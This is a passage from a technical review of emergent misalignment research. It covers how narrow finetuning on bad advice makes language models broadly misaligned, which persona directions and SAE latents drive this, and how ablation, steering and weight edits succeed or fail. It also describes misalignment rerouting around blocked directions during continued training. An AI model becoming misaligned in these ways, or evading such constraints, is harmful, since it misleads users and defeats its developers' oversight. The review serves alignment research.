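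Nadaf applied the same projection to a model finetuned on good advice, and the model kept its trained behaviour perfectly. This control does not help, because he measured the narrow behaviour with the same alignment scores as the broad behaviour. An intervention that makes every answer more aligned will preserve good advice and eliminate bad advice, whatever it does inside the model.

The persona subspace also has an average cosine of 0.565 with the assistant direction, which separates the model's default assistant character from other characters. Removing the subspace might have worked by disturbing the assistant character in general. To test this, Nadaf made the subspace perpendicular to the assistant direction and repeated the experiment. Misalignment was again 0.0%, and the average alignment score was 92.4, compared with 34.0 after ordinary finetuning, so the overlap with that one direction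 does not explain the result. However, the narrow behaviour also disappeared in the rerun, so it remains unclear whether the projection removed something specific to bad characters.

All of these results come from one 14-billion-parameter model that Nadaf finetuned with LoRA. He is an independent researcher and the paper's only author, and the paper does not appear to have been peer reviewed. None of his removal runs used insecure code, the data for which the evidence of a shared representation is weakest.

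### Adding the subspace, and removing it from a finished model

Nadaf's addition test used the original model, without any finetuning. While the model wrote its answers, he added the leading direction of the persona subspace to its activations at the same three layers. At a dose of 0.3, the added vector is 30% as long as a typical activation at that layer. As a control, he added a random vector of the same length.

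| Dose | Misaligned answers | Coherent answers | Misaligned with a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 100% | 0.0% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 100% | 0.0% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 100% | 0.0% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 98.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.50 | 5.4% | 4.7% | 1.6% |

At a dose of 0.30, the original model misbehaved more often than the model finetuned on financial advice. The rate dropped at 0.50 only because most answers were gibberish. Of the few coherent answers, 87% were misaligned.

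The smooth rise and the flat control are good evidence that adding this direction can make the untouched model give bad answers on many topics. But Nadaf obtained the direction by telling the model that a writer was reckless and harmful, so it is not very surprising that adding it made the model write recklessly. The addition test does not show that finetuning on bad advice works through the same direction, so the removal test matters more to the argument.

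Nadaf also removed the subspace from a model that was already misaligned, this time while it wrote its answers. The misalignment rate fell from 27.9% to 17.7%, a reduction of 36% (95% interval 17% to 52%). Removing a random subspace instead gave a rate of 28.2%. The finished model's misalignment therefore seems to depend partly on the subspace. The rest remains either because the model has other ways to produce misaligned answers or because projection at three layers is too weak to suppress it.

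Ablating directions taken from misaligned models has reduced misalignment more. Soligo and colleagues cut misalignment by about three quarters by ablating their direction at a single layer. Drake and Eberstadt lowered their medical model's misalignment rate from 21.4% to 3.1% by ablating its own direction at every layer, though this also made the model less coherent. A subspace obtained by describing a reckless writer may be less effective because it covers only part of what finetuning changes. But the studies used different models and questions and ablated different layers, so the gap could have other causes.

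### Why blocking the weight updates did nothing

If finetuning works through the persona subspace, one might expect to prevent misalignment by forbidding the weights to write into it. Nadaf tried this on the adapter's matrix B, which determines the directions the adapter can add to the residual stream. At every training step, he removed the part of B's gradient that lay in the persona subspace:

∇B′ = (I − UUᵀ)∇B,

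where the columns of U span the persona subspaces of all three layers. The misalignment rate was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the filter. The model gave bad financial advice in 81.9% of scored answers, compared with 80.1% without the filter, so it had learned the narrow task normally.

The two projections have such different effects because an update can activate the subspace without writing into it directly. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, x and y, where y represents the bad character, and a later layer of the original model adds 2x to y. If the filter stops the adapter from changing y directly, the adapter can raise x by 1, and the later layer then raises y by 2. The activation projection sets y to zero no matter which weights produced it.

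In another run that supports this explanation, Nadaf reversed the filter so that B could change only along the persona subspace. The misalignment rate was 11.5%, and bad financial advice fell to 50.7%. Writing directly into the subspace can therefore produce some misalignment, but ordinary finetuning produces more in other ways.

These runs trained only two kinds of weight matrix in each layer, whereas the activation experiments trained seven, so each result can be compared only with its own control. The contrast is still relevant to the causal question because it suggests that the bad character could occupy a small part of the activations even though the weight changes that bring it out are not similarly confined.

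### Three edits to the weights

Nadaf then tried to remove the disposition by editing the weights without further training. His three edits each projected a few directions out of the matrices that write into the residual stream, and all of them failed.

Nadaf tried to edit a model in a way that separated its standing tendency to behave badly from its ability to depict a bad character, such as by quoting a villain. Nadaf extracted a direction for each, removed the overlap between them, and projected the remaining "tendency" direction out of the original model's weights. The log-probability margin for misaligned answers fell by 0.23 nats, while the margin for depicting bad characters fell by 0.46. The difference between the two drops was not statistically reliable, but there was no evidence that the edit selectively reduced the tendency.

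Another edit subtracted the persona component from the adapters of already misaligned models. That component made up only about 0.3% of the adapters' weight change, and subtracting it did not selectively reduce misalignment. This would be expected from the gradient experiment, since most of the change had never pointed along the persona subspace.

For the remaining edit, Nadaf projected the persona subspace out of six matrices in the original model. He then added the persona direction to the activations. The smallest dose that raised the misalignment margin by at least four nats was 0.15 both with and without the edit. When he extracted the persona subspace again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay in the subspace he had tried to remove.

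Nadaf concludes that the edit hid the disposition without removing it. The unchanged dose only weakly supports this, because adding the direction by hand bypasses the matrices he edited. A model could lose much of its ability to produce the signal and still respond to it normally. The second extraction is more informative, since it shows that the other layers still move the activations into the subspace when the model reads a description of a reckless writer.

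All three failed edits rely on the assumption that a direction found in the activations is also the right direction to remove from the weights, so they are weaker evidence than three independent failures would be. The gradient experiment had already cast doubt on that assumption. Two of the edits were also made to a model that was not misaligned. Nadaf measured all three with log-probability margins and never checked what the edited models wrote.

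Nadaf found weight directions that finetuning uses heavily. From the updates of three misaligned models, he built an eight-dimensional "write core". In a new finetune, the core held about 17% of the squared size of the adapters' B matrices, roughly 100 times the share expected by chance. Blocking the core during training nearly eliminated that share but barely changed behaviour. The misalignment rate went from 22.6% to 20.9%, and the margin fell by 0.54 nats, compared with 0.15 when he blocked a random core. Blocking the write core did damage the model's ability to play a bad character on request, where the margin fell from 9.31 to 3.50. Finetuning can apparently produce broad misalignment without the weight directions it normally favours. Nadaf has not tried editing the write core out of a model after training.

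### Keeping the narrow behaviour

Other training-time experiments suggest that blocking broad misalignment need not eliminate the narrow behaviour. In concept ablation fine-tuning, introduced in 2025, Casademunt and colleagues project directions out of the activations throughout finetuning and then evaluate the model without the projection, as in Nadaf's removal test. Drake and Eberstadt report that the method reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. According to Nadaf, Casademunt and colleagues found their directions by comparing the original model with a misaligned finetune of it. Their result therefore supports a causal role for the directions but does not show that the original model already used them to represent a bad character.

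Drake and Eberstadt removed a single misalignment direction while training Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA. The misalignment rate was 1.6%, compared with 4.75% after ordinary finetuning and 4.4% when they removed a random direction instead. The model trained without the misalignment direction wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the random control, so it kept most of the narrow skill relative to that control. They ran each condition only once, and the misalignment rate was low even after ordinary finetuning.

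Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) ran the most extensive experiment of this kind in *BLOCK-EM*, which appeared at ICML, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and an existing SAE for its 20th layer. They finetuned the model on bad financial advice and found the latents whose activity had changed most. From these, they kept 20 that, when steered, could both induce misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one.

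Next they finetuned the original model again with an added penalty. For a latent that rises with misalignment, the penalty at each token of the training answer is

λ · max(0, z − z₀)²,

where z is the latent's activity in the model during training, z₀ is its activity in a frozen copy of the original model on the same text, and λ sets the strength. For a latent that falls with misalignment, the two activities change places. The penalty is zero unless finetuning moves a latent in the harmful direction, so the model remains free to change in other ways.

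Without the penalty, 40% of the answers to held-out questions were misaligned. A moderate penalty cut this to 21% with almost no loss of coherence, and a very strong one cut it to 2.8% but made 12% of the answers incoherent. Some of the incoherence seems to have come from later layers adjusting to the penalty. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze every layer after the 20th, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% and incoherence stayed near its original level.

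Penalising the latents found with financial data also reduced misalignment in models trained on other bad data, including health advice, legal advice and code with vulnerabilities. One setting of the penalty reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six domains and raised the share of incoherent answers by 2.7 percentage points. The models gave the bad advice they had been trained on only 4% less often, in relative terms. Penalising random latents, or the latents that had changed most, reduced misalignment less or not at all.

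This result fills part of the gap in Nadaf's. A model can evidently learn to give bad advice in one field while a constraint on a few features keeps most of that behaviour from spreading, so the narrow and broad behaviours are separable, at least in this model and over one pass through the data. But Ustaomeroglu and Qu used a misaligned model to help choose their latents, so unlike Nadaf they did not identify the representation before any misaligned model existed.

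### Misalignment that returns by another route

Misalignment gradually returned with further passes through the training data, even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three possible explanations: the SAE's latents had changed their meaning, later layers had adapted to get around the constraint, or the model was using other directions at or before layer 20.

The SAE still reconstructed the activations well, so it is less likely that the latents changed meaning. Misalignment returned even when the later layers were frozen, so it does not depend on changes to those layers. It disappeared when the researchers replaced the layer-20 activations of each generated token with those of the original model, so the harmful signal must already have been present at that layer, outside the directions the penalty covered.

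They then repeated their search on the model whose misalignment had returned and found new latents at layer 20 that could steer its behaviour. Blocking these together with the original 20 latents kept misalignment lower during long training. Nadaf reports that Chen and colleagues saw something similar with persona vectors, where, when they penalised movement along a trait's direction during finetuning, the model represented the trait along other directions.

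The original 20 latents were thus a cause of misalignment, but the model could also become misaligned without them. If blocking a representation prevents misalignment for one pass through the data, that shows only that the model tends to use that representation when it is available. Showing that misalignment depends on it would require blocking it for as long as the model kept training.

Nadaf's projection, by contrast, still worked through a second pass. It may be harder to evade because it removes whole subspaces at three layers, whereas the penalty only discourages 20 latents at one layer. However, his model also gave no bad financial advice when tested. If the projection stopped the model from learning the narrow lesson at all, a second pass would have had little to reroute.

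### Steering during training

Subtracting a bad direction during finetuning can increase misalignment instead of preventing it. When Drake and Eberstadt did this while training every weight of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from 24.0% to 51.2% in their first run, and from an average of 24.2% to 49.7% over three runs. Subtracting random vectors of the same length gave rates between 15.5% and 19.4%, below the rate without subtraction in every run.

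Drake and Eberstadt's explanation is that training compensated for the steering. Suppose the training answers fit best when the activation along the bad direction is c, and the researcher adds s to it at every step. If the original model contributes nothing along this direction, the weights must learn to contribute

w = c − s.

With c = 3 and no steering, the weights learn 3. If the researcher subtracts 4 (s = −4), the weights have to learn 7 to reach the same value, and that 7 remains when the steering stops. Real finetuning involves many directions and need not compensate exactly, but this compensation would explain why steering away from misalignment made the finished model worse.

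The same reasoning explains an opposite method that Chen and colleagues call preventative steering. They add the persona vector during finetuning, which reduces the training pressure on the weights to learn it, and stop adding it afterwards. Here s = 3 would leave w = 0. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also tested this method and found that their own penalty reduced misalignment more for a similar loss of narrow performance.

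Drake and Eberstadt also steered a model towards the misalignment direction while training it on insecure code, and this produced no more misalignment than steering with a random vector. They take this as evidence that broad misalignment is more than movement along a single direction. The compensation account predicts the same result without requiring that conclusion, because steering towards the direction leaves the weights less to learn.

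The doubling is useful causal evidence because a generic disturbance should not cause it, and random vectors of equal length did not. It is harder to say when blocking a direction will backfire. Drake and Eberstadt propose that removal works when the harm in the training data is hidden, as in insecure code, but can backfire when the harm is open, as in bad medical advice. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, since the successful experiment used projection, LoRA and a 32-billion-parameter model, while the one that backfired used subtraction, full finetuning and a 7-billion-parameter model.

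Ustaomeroglu and Qu reduced misalignment from openly bad advice, as did Nadaf, which suggests that the subtraction is a more likely explanation for Drake and Eberstadt's medical result than the data. Projection holds the activation along a direction at zero whatever the weights contribute, so increasing that contribution during training has no effect. Repeating the medical run with projection instead of subtraction, and everything else unchanged, would show whether the operation or the data made the difference.

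## Where the misaligned representation comes from

Nadaf extracted his persona subspace from a chat model, so it could come from either pretraining or alignment training, in which developers turn a text predictor into a helpful and harmless assistant. Pretraining alone might produce the misaligned persona, because human writing includes many villains, swindlers and reckless advisers, and a model needs to represent them to predict such text well. Or pretraining might leave only scattered knowledge of many kinds of bad behaviour, which alignment training then combines into one persona. Teaching a model what the assistant does and what it must never do could define both the assistant and its opposite.

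These accounts predict different results in a base model, which has had no alignment training. If the misaligned persona comes from pretraining, researchers should be able to extract a direction for it from the base model, steer the base model with that direction, and find much the same direction later in the chat model. Finetuning the base model on bad advice should also make it broadly misaligned. If the persona comes mostly from alignment training, the direction should be missing or indistinct in the base model and become clear only as alignment training proceeds. Both stages could also contribute, with pretraining producing representations of bad characters and alignment training producing the assistant persona that those characters can replace.

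Some direct evidence comes from models with less alignment training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues saw what looked like emergent misalignment in a pretrained model. Wang and colleagues misaligned a helpful-only GPT-4o that had no refusal training but had still learned to be an assistant, so their result only partly tests the alignment account. The SAE containing their toxic persona latent learned its dictionary from the base model, so the base model must already have used something like that direction, although perhaps only to represent characters in a story.

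### Tracing the features to web documents

Vetter and colleagues looked for what kind of text activates the features they had found by SAE diffing. The developers of their four models have not published the pretraining data, so the team instead used one million web documents from Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus, spread equally over 24 topics. For each of 23 features that had caused misalignment under steering, they ranked the documents by the feature's average activity over all tokens in the document. Activity fell by a factor of 3 to 15 between the top 1,000 and the top 30,000, so they treated the top 1,000 as representative of what a feature responds to.

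Many of these documents describe dark fictional characters, often on fan sites, or tell stories of manipulation and domination. Gemma 3's jailbreak persona feature was the most clearly associated with villains. Other features responded to coercion and control, including first-person accounts of abuse and reports in which vigilantes present harm as self-defence. The top documents for the sarcasm features shared irony and mockery but ranged widely in topic and genre, and many came from blogs and opinion posts. Few adult pages activated any given feature, but those that did activated it strongly, some because of dark roleplay and others because of the urgent tone of their advertising.

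To check that training on the documents would make the targeted feature more active, Vetter and colleagues finetuned each model on the raw top 1,000 documents for each of its features. The targeted feature became more active in 21 of the 23 cases, and in eight its increase was among the 200 largest.

This is good evidence about what the features represent, but weaker evidence about their origin. A feature for villains will respond to a story about a villain whether the model formed the feature in pretraining or in alignment training. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that such documents taught the models these features, and that the particular documents may not have been in the models' training data. The direct test would be to add such documents to the pretraining data or remove them, which they could not afford to do.

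### Why topical relevance was not enough

If a feature comes from stories about villains, finetuning on those stories might produce emergent misalignment. Vetter and colleagues tested this with documents for one feature from each of Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Llama. They filtered the top 50,000 documents for quality and misaligned content, had a language model write a user prompt that each document could plausibly answer, and kept the 1,000 best pairs. In one version, GPT-4o-mini cleaned up the web formatting but kept the human author's content and tone. In the other, it used the document only as inspiration for a new question and answer. As a baseline, they made synthetic pairs from randomly chosen documents.

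The misalignment rates below come from runs with 1,000 examples and the same learning rate:

| Training data | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written documents, cleaned up | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| Synthetic pairs based on the same documents | 6.3% | 10.4% |
| Synthetic pairs based on random documents | 3.8% | 4.0% |

Training on the human-written documents mostly damaged the models' coherence. Incoherent answers made up 73% of the total for Gemma 2 and 32% for Gemma 3. Gentler training kept the models coherent but did not make them misaligned. The synthetic pairs left far more answers coherent, and pairs based on documents for the Gemma 3 feature also gave Gemma 2 a misalignment rate of 10.8% at a lower learning rate. These rates are still well below those from training on bad medical, legal or security advice.

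The failure likely occurred because a web page placed in the assistant's turn mainly teaches the model to write web pages. After training on the raw documents, the models often produced text that resembled a web page instead of an answer. In a synthetic pair, by contrast, an assistant responds badly to a user, so the example shows how the assistant behaves. Vetter and colleagues suggest that finetuning attaches a persona from pretraining to the assistant's role rather than creating a new one. A story about a villain can teach the model what villains are like, but it does little to link them to the assistant.

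Even with the right format, the topic of the documents affects misalignment. Across models and learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as high with pairs based on the selected documents as with pairs based on random ones (95% interval 1.5 to 3.5). Vetter and colleagues conclude that content contributes the larger share of the effect. The table shows this for Gemma 3, but in Gemma 2 the random documents alone produced more than half of the misalignment.

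The synthetic pairs differ from the cleaned-up documents in two ways: they are proper answers, and a language model wrote them. Vetter and colleagues knew of no case in which finetuning on human-written text had caused emergent misalignment, so machine phrasing might be essential. Zhang and colleagues may have found such a case. They trained models on either the most downvoted or the most upvoted human answers to chemistry questions from a Stack Exchange archive. Both sets made the models broadly misaligned, and the downvoted answers did so more. This suggests that the question-and-answer format matters more than who wrote the text. But the upvoted answers also did harm, which suggests some general damage from finetuning, and Zhang and colleagues mostly report average harmlessness scores instead of rates of coherent misaligned answers. This calls for caution because when Wang and colleagues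 used human-written data, nearly all the apparent misalignment came from incoherent checkpoints.

### Persona vectors during pretraining

A more direct way to find out when a representation forms is to look for it in checkpoints saved during pretraining. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) did this with 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published its intermediate weights. They studied four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour.

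Base models do not follow system prompts, so the team described a character in the third person, such as a man called Alex who intends to cause harm, and asked what Alex would do if he found a neighbour's lost wallet. For each trait, the model wrote 100 continuations under a description with the trait and others under an opposite description. The team filtered the continuations and used them to compute a persona vector in the usual way. To steer a model, they added the vector, scaled to c times the length of a typical activation in that model. Activations change greatly in size during pretraining, so this scaling keeps steering strengths comparable between checkpoints.

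Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The evil vector reached roughly its full steering effect after about 12 billion tokens, whereas a humour vector had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The representations may form even earlier than these results suggest, because the method cannot detect them until the model can write coherent text in character.

Vectors from these early checkpoints also steered the finished chat model, which had been through three further stages: supervised finetuning on example conversations, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that alignment training inherits these directions instead of building them. Steering towards evil or sycophancy became less effective mainly at the DPO stage,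 so preference training seems to suppress the expression of these traits without removing the directions.

However, the earliest vectors differ from those at the end of pretraining, with a cosine of only about 0.3 between them. That is far above chance, but only about 9% of the early vector's squared length lies along the final direction. Adding the early vector at strength c still pushes the activations by about 0.3c along the final direction, which may be enough to steer the model even if the rest of the vector doesn't help. Successful steering with an early vector therefore shows that part of the direction persisted, but doesn't show that the direction was fully formed. Later vectors generally steered the chat model more strongly, as one would expect if the direction was still developing. The evil character also changed during early pretraining, with sadism becoming more common in the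 continuations.

The team repeated the work on Apertus-8B, a multilingual open model whose earliest available checkpoint comes 1.4% of the way through pretraining. The results were broadly similar, except that evil vectors from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the chat version. This exception matters because evil is the trait closest to emergent misalignment. In Apertus, either the evil direction that works on the chat version formed late, or alignment training changed how the model responds to the early one.

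These experiments show that a base model can represent an evil character as a direction, which contradicts the strongest form of the alignment account. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did not train any of the models on bad advice, so the experiments do not show that narrow finetuning uses this direction.

### The assistant and its opposite

The alignment account assumes that training an assistant also defines a character opposed to it. *The Assistant Axis* offers a way to examine this assumption, because it maps where a model's default assistant lies among other characters. Lu and colleagues had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. Each model gave 1,200 answers per role, and the researchers averaged each role's activations over the answers that were sufficiently in character. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along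 which these averages varied most.

The first component ran from fantastical or dramatic characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles like reviewer and consultant. The default assistant was almost at the reviewer and consultant end, but near the middle on the other leading components. Lu and colleagues defined the assistant axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over all roles the model fully played.

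To test whether this axis predates alignment training, the researchers extracted it from the chat versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and used it to steer the corresponding base models. The base models completed openings such as "My job is to", with 400 completions at each steering strength. Steering towards the assistant produced more completions about therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals, and fewer about people with a religious purpose. The assistant therefore seems to build on helpful human characters from pretraining, with later training adding features such as being an AI.

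Lu and colleagues also repeated the component analysis on the Gemma 2 base model and found nearly identical components. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the base model read answers that the chat model had written. Any competent model would represent the differences in vocabulary and tone between answers written in the role of a ghost and those written in the role of a consultant. The steering result does not have this problem.

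The far end of the axis is a mixture of characters unlike the assistant, including hermits, pilgrims and whales, rather than an evil assistant. Angels and demons lie about equally far from the assistant, but a model playing a demon gives harmful answers more often. Across roles, distance from the assistant correlated moderately with harmful answers in the next turn (0.39 to 0.52). Leaving the assistant's character makes bad behaviour more likely, but something else determines whether the new character is bad. This fits Nadaf's finding that his intervention worked equally well after he removed the assistant direction from the persona subspace.

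Alignment training may still reorganise harmful behaviour without creating an opposite character. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, tested this by deleting individual weights. For each weight W, they estimated the effect of deletion from

I = W · ∂L/∂W,

where L is the loss on harmful answers from a jailbroken model. If I is negative, setting W to zero should make those answers less probable. The team deleted the weights with the most negative scores, sparing any that were important for ordinary tasks. Deleting about 0.001% of the weights or fewer sharply reduced harmful answers under jailbreaks and left most other abilities largely intact.

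This worked much better in aligned models than in their base versions, where reducing harmful answers cut general ability more. In the OLMo-3-7B checkpoints up to supervised finetuning, the separation between harmful answers and general ability depended largely on refusal and collapsed once the researchers disabled it. From DPO onwards, they could impair harmful answers even in a model that could no longer refuse. Moskvoretskii and colleagues saw evil and sycophancy become harder to steer at the DPO stage in the same model family, so it is a good place to look for signs that the bad character becomes more distinct.

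But the sharpening that Orgad and colleagues found may not concern emergent misalignment. They also used models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice to identify weights that contribute to emergent misalignment. Deleting these weights before finetuning reduced broad misalignment, often even when the finetuning data came from another field, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. Deleting the weights for harmful answers did not have this effect. So complying with a request for malware and volunteering bad advice seem to depend on different weights, and alignment training could concentrate the weights for complying without creating the character that volunteers bad advice.

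### Pretraining on text about AI

A more specific source of the bad character might be human-written stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model that learns from these how an AI behaves might behave the same way when it takes the role of an AI assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by controlling the models' pretraining data, which allows much stronger causal conclusions than tracing features to documents afterwards.

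They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI, using a blocklist that flagged about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in difficult situations. In one model's documents the AI systems chose misaligned actions, and in the other's they chose aligned ones.

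The test had 4,174 questions, each offering an AI assistant one aligned and one misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions and none of the other 1,503. The base models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

| Pretraining text | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
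| Misaligned AI documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AI documents added | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly affects what a model expects an AI assistant to do, even before alignment training. The evidence that bad examples teach bad behaviour is weaker than the evidence that good examples teach good behaviour. Tice and colleagues presented the answers in both orders, so a model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time. The model trained on text about misaligned AI chose it 51% of the time, which is no different from guessing, and the increase did not extend to new situations. Removing discussion of AI from the training data lowered the rate of misaligned choices in both sets of questions, which is better evidence that ordinary web text has some harmful influence.

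Part of the effect persisted after alignment training. After supervised finetuning and DPO, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about aligned AI chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. However, the model trained on text about misaligned AI also ended up less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. They did only one pretraining run per condition, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

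Tice and colleagues also found that pretraining on text about aligned AI does not protect a model from emergent misalignment. Improving the model's expectations about AI assistants evidently leaves intact whatever narrow finetuning exploits. That would make sense if the bad character came from human and fictional villains, as the documents in Vetter and colleagues' search suggest, since good stories about AI do not remove those villains from the training data. It would make equal sense if alignment training created the character later. The result therefore counts against text about AI as the main source, but does not show whether the character comes from pretraining or alignment training.

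### Comparing pretrained and misaligned models

Perhaps finetuning on bad advice undoes alignment training and returns the model to how it behaved after pretraining. If so, a misaligned model should give its worst answers to the same questions as the pretrained model. Zhang and colleagues tested this by finetuning two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on insecure code and several kinds of advice. They sampled 50 or 100 answers to each question, had a judge score each answer from 0 (harmful) to 100 (harmless), and correlated the misaligned model's average score for each question with the pretrained model's.

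| Question set | Questions | Misaligned models compared | Average correlation | Significant at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard emergent-misalignment questions | 24 | 16 | 0.28 | 0% |
| General user questions | 1,414 | 5 | 0.30 | 60% |
| Questions about harmful topics | 320 | 7 | 0.30 | 86% |

The spread of scores within each question also correlated weakly between the models, at about 0.2. With only 24 questions, a correlation must exceed about 0.5 to be significant at this level, so the first row provides little evidence. In the larger sets the scores are usually related, but a correlation of 0.3 means the pretrained model's scores account for only about 9% of the variation in the misaligned model's scores.

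A correlation of only about 0.3 is evidence against a simple return to pretrained behaviour, which should have produced a much closer match. It is also poor evidence for a persona inherited from pretraining, because some questions give any model more opportunity to say something harmful, and that alone would produce a positive correlation. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing the misaligned models with a pretrained model from another family. If the correlation were again about 0.3, it would reflect the questions and not the models' shared history. The low correlation does not rule out an inherited persona either, because a base model could contain a representation of a bad character but seldom use it when answering questions. The base model's difficulty in following instructions may also have lowered the correlation.

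Zhang and colleagues could predict the misaligned scores somewhat better from internal activations. A regression using only the activations on each question before narrow finetuning explained 20% to 50% of the variation. But the regression worked with activations from either the pretrained model or the chat model, so it does not show which stage of training produced the relevant structure.

### The missing measurement

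Nobody has yet followed the representation that matters for emergent misalignment through the stages of training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced persona vectors but did not test their role in narrow finetuning. Nadaf tested that role but extracted his subspace only from an aligned chat model, and he states that its origin remains open. Drake and Eberstadt's comparison of base and chat misalignment directions comes closest, but the measured similarity depends heavily on whitening.

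Researchers could extract Nadaf's subspace from a base model and from each successive alignment checkpoint. OLMo-3 would suit this well because its checkpoints after supervised finetuning, DPO and reinforcement learning are public. Nadaf's method needs little change for a base model, since the model only has to read a fixed answer after a description of a reckless or careful writer. Every checkpoint could therefore read the same text, and researchers could include checkpoints too early to write fluently. Extracting style subspaces in the same way would show how much any such subspace shifts during training.

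High overlap between the base and chat subspaces would suggest that the misaligned representation comes from pretraining, while a sudden change at supervised finetuning or DPO would point to alignment training. Overlap alone would not be enough to identify the source, because the part that changes might be the part that causes misalignment. Researchers would also need to finetune the chat model on bad advice while removing the subspace found in the base model. If this prevented broad misalignment as effectively as removing the chat model's own subspace does, the part that causes misalignment was present before alignment training.

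## Why the broad solution can be easier to learn

A model may contain a representation of a bad character, but finetuning does not have to use it. Examples of bad medical advice contain nothing about other topics, so a narrow solution fits them as well as a broad one. But ordinary finetuning often produces the broad solution. According to the preference claim, this is because the broad solution is easier to learn, though "easier" still needs to be defined.

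### Efficiency and stability

Soligo and colleagues (2026) argued for the preference claim. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, summarise the argument that becoming misaligned in general takes a smaller change to the weights than becoming misaligned in one domain, and gives a more stable solution. Zhang and colleagues describe these as measures of efficiency and stability.

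The size of a weight change is its norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual weights. If two weight changes fit the examples equally well, the one with the smaller norm is more efficient. Finetuning tends to reach smaller changes first because it starts from a finished model and moves in small steps.

A solution is usually called stable, or flat, if small random changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Stability is harder to compare than size. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) points out that rescaling the weights in some common networks can make a solution look much sharper or flatter without changing the network's output. LoRA adapters have the same problem, since multiplying B by 10 and dividing A by 10 leaves the product BA unchanged, but a change of fixed size to A then has ten times the effect. The result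 of comparing two adapters' stability therefore depends on how the researcher scales the random changes.

Researchers also disagree about whether training favours flat solutions. The review concludes that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each update from a small random batch of examples, typically does, though some kinds of noise in the training labels can reverse this. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) solves a simplified model exactly, assuming that SGD settles where its updates fluctuate least. In that model, the solution with the least fluctuation is the flattest one only under special conditions. So even if the broad solution is more stable, this may not be why training finds it. Nadaf also found no unusually flat direction in the loss along his persona subspace.

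Kaczér and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues also found more direct evidence that finetuning favors the broad solution. A penalty on drift from the original model suppressed emergent misalignment, but the model became broadly misaligned after very little training without it. This suggests that the model keeps the narrow solution only while a constraint like this penalty is in place.

### A toy case with two weights

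A small calculation shows how training can favour the broad solution without favouring bad behaviour itself. The numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose a model's output measures how badly it behaves, from 0 (as before finetuning) to 1 (as badly as the training examples). Every input has a shared feature of size 3, which could represent that a user is asking for advice. Medical inputs also have a domain marker of size 1. The output is the shared feature times a weight w₁, plus the marker times a weight w₂. Both weights start at zero because they represent changes to the original model.

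A medical input is then (3, 1), and an input from another domain is (3, 0). Finetuning on bad medical advice asks only for an output of 1 on medical inputs:

3w₁ + w₂ = 1.

Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this equation. Two of them are:

| Solution | Weights | Squared norm | Output on medical inputs | Output elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest weights | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
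| Narrow | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The shared feature is three times as large as the marker, so the same weight produces three times as much output on the shared feature as on the marker. The solution with the smallest weights is therefore almost completely broad, and the narrow solution's squared norm is ten times as large.

Gradient descent finds the smallest solution without explicitly minimizing size. Every update is a multiple of the input (3, 1), so weights that start at (0, 0) can move only along the line through (0, 0) and (3, 1), and they reach an output of 1 at (0.3, 0.1). *Direction Matters* (2020) describes the general result that, in linear regression, gradient descent ends at the solution closest to its starting point.

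The breadth of the solution is a matter of degree. If the shared feature has size s and the marker has size m, the output elsewhere is

s² / (s² + m²).

This gives 0.9 for sizes 3 and 1, 0.5 for equal sizes, and 0.1 for sizes 1 and 3. The narrow solution is therefore easier to learn when the training inputs have a strong marker and share little with other inputs.

The toy model supports the stability claim less clearly. The squared error (3w₁ + w₂ − 1)² has the same curvature at every solution, so random changes of a fixed size to the weights raise the loss equally at the broad and narrow solutions. If the size of the changes is proportional to the solution's norm, they raise the loss ten times as much at the narrow solution.

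### Adding examples from outside the domain

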